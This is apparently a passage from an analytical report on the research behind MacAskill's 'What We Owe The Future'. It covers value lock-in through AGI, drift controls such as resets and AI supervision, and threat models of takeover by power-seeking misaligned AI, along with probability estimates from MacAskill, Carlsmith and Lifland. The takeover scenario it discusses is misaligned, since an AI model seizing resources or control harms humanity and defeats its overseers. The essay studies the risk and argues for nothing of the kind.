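A year before the book, MacAskill and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves defended the strong form of longtermism in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They claim that, in certain important decisions, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. If both claims are true, a decision-maker can begin by looking only at far-future effects.

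The weaker view in *What We Owe The Future* depends only on the book's three opening premises: future people matter, there could be many of them, and we can improve their lives.

The reports support the second premise well. Even Newberry's cautious estimate implies a very large number of future lives, although it is an average that depends partly on small chances of humanity lasting a very long time. The larger estimate matters more to the strong view. An action that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves about 110,000 expected lives if the future holds 110 trillion, and 10²¹ if it holds 10³⁰. With numbers this large, almost any far-future project beats almost any present one, provided that it is right to act on tiny probabilities, which research on the Sun's energy cannot settle.

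Support for the third premise is more mixed. Carbon dioxide emissions show that people can change the world for hundreds of thousands of years. Sevilla's review shows that social changes can last for centuries, but not that anyone can steer them. Extinction would be permanent, so reducing that risk avoids the problem of fading effects, but someone still has to show that a particular project reduces it.

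The first premise is moral. Halstead believes that the welfare of future people should count fully, but his climate data can't prove it. Similarly, Fabiano's neuron estimates can't show whether an animal's moral weight is proportional to its number of neurons. If it is, the average wild mammal, with about 875 million neurons, counts for about 44 average fish, with about 20 million each.

The reports also cannot establish whether it is a loss if happy people never come to exist. Someone who thinks it isn't could accept all of Newberry's figures and still see little reason to prevent extinction for the sake of future generations, though they would have reason to leave a better world for the people who will be born anyway.

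## How did the research shape what the book says about AI and value lock-in?

Two years before the book came out, AI was a small part of MacAskill's case for longtermism. In a talk at Harvard University, MacAskill (2020) described three ways to influence the very long run: limiting climate change, preventing the collapse of civilisation, and improving society's values. AI came up only near the end, in a list of four areas to work on. He said it "really warrants a lecture, or many lectures, of its own".

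MacAskill had already discussed value lock-in in the talk, but without connecting it to machines. He compared cultures with species. Once *Homo sapiens* became dominant, chimpanzees and bonobos lost any chance to shape the future. He argued that if one culture took over the world in the same way, people would have very little reason to depart from its values.

AI has a larger place in an early draft of the introduction and first chapter of *What We Owe The Future*. The draft is unsigned and undated, but it is almost certainly MacAskill's, from mid-2020. The writer cofounded the charity Giving What We Can, as MacAskill did, and describes the protests over the killing of George Floyd as ongoing. Several examples also match the Harvard talk. The plan at that stage was for a chapter on values, then a separate one on shaping the development of advanced AI, then one on great-power war.

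The draft also comes close to the later argument about lock-in. MacAskill writes that Stalin, Mao or Hitler might have held power for thousands of years if they had had technology to extend their lives, and that advanced surveillance and an automated army could have crushed any uprising. This scenario involves several separate inventions but not AGI.

Chapter 4 of the published book covers both AI and lock-in, and presents AGI as the main way lock-in could happen. Chapter 5, on extinction, covers asteroids, engineered diseases and great-power war, and its notes cite nothing on AI risk. The EA Forum's wiki summary of *What We Owe The Future* lists misaligned AI among the extinction risks in part three, but the notes on AI takeover belong to chapter 4.

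### The evidence that MacAskill took out

The clearest effect of the foundation's research on this chapter was to remove material based on persistence studies, the kind of research that Sevilla later checked. MacAskill relied heavily on these studies in 2020. At Harvard he described studies of the plough, the slave trades and medieval Indian ports. The draft introduction opens with the legacy of slavery and includes the claim that the slave trades are a significant part of why sub-Saharan Africa is poor. A bracketed reminder in a footnote reads "not sure if I can stand by this causal claim".

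MacAskill left out the findings of these studies, which had been among his main evidence that values persist. According to the online notes to What We Owe The Future, criticism of the field's methods led him to commission Sevilla's review, and after it he no longer felt confident enough to include the findings. Sevilla's verdict was mildly favourable, so MacAskill was applying a fairly strict standard.

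The published chapter draws on history instead, and its main example is ancient China. The Qin dynasty burned books and executed scholars, and the Han dynasty that followed eventually made Confucianism the official philosophy. Confucianism then dominated public life for more than a thousand years. This shows that a government can entrench values for a long time, but it is one case, and MacAskill chose it because it succeeded.

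### How AGI could lock in values

MacAskill begins by claiming that the world's values can still change. He compares them to molten glass that is still soft enough to blow into many shapes but is cooling and may soon set. Earlier attempts to make a society's values permanent eventually failed, partly because rulers died and rival ideas survived somewhere.

AGI could remove the first of these obstacles, because software doesn't age and anyone who has it can copy it. The notes use the video game *Pong* as an example. Atari released a software version in 1977, and people can still play it online. An AGI system could likewise outlast the computer it first ran on, with its goals intact.

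Someone would first have to give the system those goals. The notes describe two ways of training an AI system on examples of what a person does. In behavioural cloning, the system learns to copy the behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, it infers the goal behind the behaviour and then learns to pursue it. The second method looks more useful for lock-in, since a goal can guide decisions in situations the person never faced.

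Finally, some economic models predict that growth would keep accelerating once AI could replace human workers, provided the number of AI workers could grow faster than the human population does now. A group that controlled AGI might then outgrow all its rivals and suppress competing values. MacAskill concludes that the group's ideology "could in principle persist as long as civilisation does".

The growth models are a weak point. MacAskill acknowledges in the notes that the result depends on whether useful ideas are getting harder to find, and on how easily AI can replace the other inputs to production. If one essential input stays scarce, it could hold back the whole economy. However, he allows that lock-in could come from many AI systems together rather than a single all-powerful one, and from AI that lacks some human abilities, such as handling physical objects.

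MacAskill cites the philosopher Toby Ord on why people might want to fix their values forever. Ord points out that even reasonable moral views often imply that they should be locked in, because otherwise a tempting rival might replace them. MacAskill would prefer a world where people keep exploring moral questions. He accepts that this is a paradox, since they might have to lock in some rules to keep everything else open.

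In a long endnote, MacAskill estimated a more than 80 percent chance of value lock-in at some point, if civilisation lasts long enough, and a more than 10 percent chance of it this century. These figures include the lock-in of good values as well as bad ones, and cases where several value systems persist together, so they are not estimates of the chance of permanent tyranny. He added that he would probably disagree with several of the note's numbers by the time the book was out.

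### Takeover by misaligned AI

In the lock-in scenario, AI does what its owners want. MacAskill treats takeover by misaligned AI as a different danger, in which the systems pursue goals that no human chose. The usual argument for this danger is that power and resources are useful for almost any goal. In an example from the notes, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, might take over all the Earth's resources to build bigger computers.

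MacAskill put the chance of such a takeover this century at about 3 percent, though he found the idea of being "misaligned with human preferences" rather vague. He put the risk of civilisation ending in any other way this century at between 0.1 and 1 percent. By these estimates, misaligned AI was at least three times as dangerous as everything in the extinction chapter, but he was still much more worried about the lock-in of bad human values.

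MacAskill kept AI takeover out of the extinction chapter because AI systems might carry on a civilisation of their own after taking control from humans. The value of the future would then depend on how good that civilisation was. In a note, he imagines a society of AI systems that reason about morality and stay open to changing their minds, and says he feels "clueless" about whether it would be better or worse than one tied to human values.

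### What AGI and Lock-In adds

The book gives the lock-in argument in a few pages. *AGI and Lock-In*, a supplementary report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, works through it in about 40 pages. They claim that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

Such an institution would first have to store its values without losing any detail. Written laws are open to interpretation, but the institution could store an entire AI mind, or a digital copy of a human one, and ask that mind what to do in a new situation. Digital error correction would protect the stored copy. In the simplest version, a computer keeps three copies of each piece of data and goes with the majority when they disagree. If each copy independently has a one in a million chance of going wrong between checks, the chance that at least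 two do is about three in a trillion. Keeping copies in many places would also protect them against local disasters.

The institution would then need workers who act on those values. Human officials have their own ambitions, but AGI systems could do all the work if their designers knew how to align them. Nobody knew how to do that when the report came out. Finnveden and his coauthors suspect that people could solve the problem with enough time and effort, because developers can test AI systems in simulations and may learn to read their thoughts. If people fail but keep building more powerful AI anyway, misaligned AI would probably end up in control. Progress on alignment would reduce that risk, but it would also give people the means to lock in their own values.

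Perfect storage doesn't stop values from drifting, since a working AI system has to learn, and what it learns may change what it wants. The report suggests several defences:

- Restart a fresh copy of the original system for important decisions, and tell it only what it needs to know.
- Regularly reset systems that do routine work.
- Have other AI systems supervise and retest those that need long experience.
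- Put a question to many systems with slightly different histories and take the majority view.

Voting only helps against random drift. If learning more about the world pushes every copy in the same direction, the majority will drift too. An institution could respond by banning the kinds of thinking that change minds, including most philosophy. Finnveden and his coauthors accept that institutions that allow open-ended philosophy might all end up with similar values, wherever they started. In that case, only institutions that refuse to consider certain questions could lock in any values they chose.

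Finally, the institution would have to survive attack and disaster. In the report's clearest case, most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. It could then watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution. Natural disasters would be a smaller problem, because the worst of them threaten civilisation mainly by blocking sunlight for a few years, and a well-prepared AI civilisation could use other sources of energy. Powerful aliens or the eventual exhaustion of usable energy could still end its rule.

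All of this is about feasibility. Finnveden and his coauthors say little about whether people would want such an institution, and they acknowledge that almost nobody might choose one if they couldn't change it later. Their report makes MacAskill's "in principle" claim more believable, but it isn't evidence for his figure of 80 percent.

### Did the report influence the book?

*AGI and Lock-In* originated outside the Forethought Foundation. It began as an unfinished report that Riedel prepared while he worked at Open Philanthropy. Finnveden, the lead author, did most of the work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in a programme for new researchers. Shulman contributed many of the ideas. Finnveden had moved to Open Philanthropy by the time the report appeared in October 2022.

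That was about two months after the book's American publication, but MacAskill may have seen a draft. In a note to chapter 4, he recommends the report to readers who want more detail on how AI could enable lock-in. He therefore knew of the work when he completed the online notes, but the recommendation doesn't show that he took any particular argument from it. He also thanks Shulman in the notes, but for a point in chapter 1 rather than in the chapter on AI.

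MacAskill had other sources for the same idea. In his notes, he mentions Ord's 2020 discussion of lock-in and the economist Bryan Caplan's 2008 work on how technology could make totalitarian rule last longer. He used work by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, who were both at Open Philanthropy, for estimates of when AGI might arrive.

The book team's own work is hard to identify in the pages on AI. MacAskill credits Halstead by name with a calculation in a note on climate change, but he credits no member of the team in the notes on AI. The team may well have helped with these pages, as it did with the rest of the book, though the notes show that much of the published thinking behind them came from elsewhere.

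### Was 3 percent too low?

Two weeks after publication, the forecaster Eli Lifland argued in *My take on What We Owe the Future* (elifland, 2022) that the book badly underestimates the risk of misaligned AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover this century at 35 percent, more than ten times MacAskill's figure.

Lifland used a method from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, one of the book's advisers. It splits the path to catastrophe into six steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

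- By 2100, people can afford to build AI that plans, understands its situation and beats humans at gaining power: 80 percent.
- They have strong incentives to build and use it: 85 percent.
- Making it safe is much harder than making it look attractive to use: 75 percent.
- Some systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 90 percent.
- They permanently disempower humanity: 80 percent.
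- This destroys most of the future's potential value: 95 percent.

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 35 percent. Lifland first published 40 percent, then corrected it after a reader found that he had left out one of the numbers. Another reader thought it suspicious that six different questions all had answers between 75 and 95 percent. The result is sensitive to small changes of opinion. If every step had a probability of 60 percent, the product would be about 5 percent, close to MacAskill's estimate. Carlsmith began at 5 percent and later moved to more than 10 percent, for the period up to 2070.

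Lifland also added forecasts from Samotsvety, a forecasting group he belongs to. The group gave a 25 percent chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe comes first. It also gave a 32 percent chance of AGI within 20 years and an 81 percent chance by 2100 of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The group chose its members mainly for their good scores on earlier questions, but there is no track record for questions like these. Its forecasts are also not fully independent of Lifland's, since the members had discussed Carlsmith's report together.

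Much of the disagreement is about timing. MacAskill gave a 30 percent chance to much faster economic growth this century. Lifland added the 3 percent for takeover and inferred that MacAskill gave transformative AI about a 33 percent chance by 2100, which is low compared with the research that MacAskill cites. Cotra's model compares the computing power needed to train transformative AI with various biological processes, and her best guess was a 50 percent chance by 2050. Her cautious assumptions moved that date to 2090. Davidson used a different method and gave AGI about an 8 percent chance by 2036.

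MacAskill's short reply to Lifland praised the review but said he was too busy to respond properly. He had already given some reasons for optimism in August, in answer to a reader on the EA Forum. He expected AI itself to help a lot with safety research. He thought society was very cautious about new technology, and that governments were happy to slow it down. He doubted that AGI would arrive very soon or improve extremely fast, so he expected people to have time to react. He also wasn't convinced by the arguments that alignment is extremely hard. He accepted that very fast progress was possible, and that much of the risk lay there.

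Lifland's other complaint, which is fair, was that readers would not learn what MacAskill considered most important because the key numbers were in an endnote. In a comment that Lifland quotes, MacAskill said he was among those who think most existential risk (the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential) comes from AI. He also said that AI risk "doesn't do great" in message testing with the educated public. On launch day he explained that he had wanted to show that people can improve the long-term future in many ways, and that ranking those ways would have taken several more books. The few pages on AI takeover therefore reflect the book's audience and purpose as well as his view of the evidence.

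### MacAskill's later views

In 2022 MacAskill preferred building up resources for the coming decades to policy work that would matter only if AGI came soon. By 2025 he saw preparing for AGI as more urgent. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and that people should start now.

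MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures*, also from 2025, keeps the book's view that humanity could survive and still fall far short of the best future it could achieve. He still argues that AGI could let institutions last almost indefinitely. He now treats complete lock-in as only one possibility, since decisions made this century could also have lasting effects without determining the whole future.
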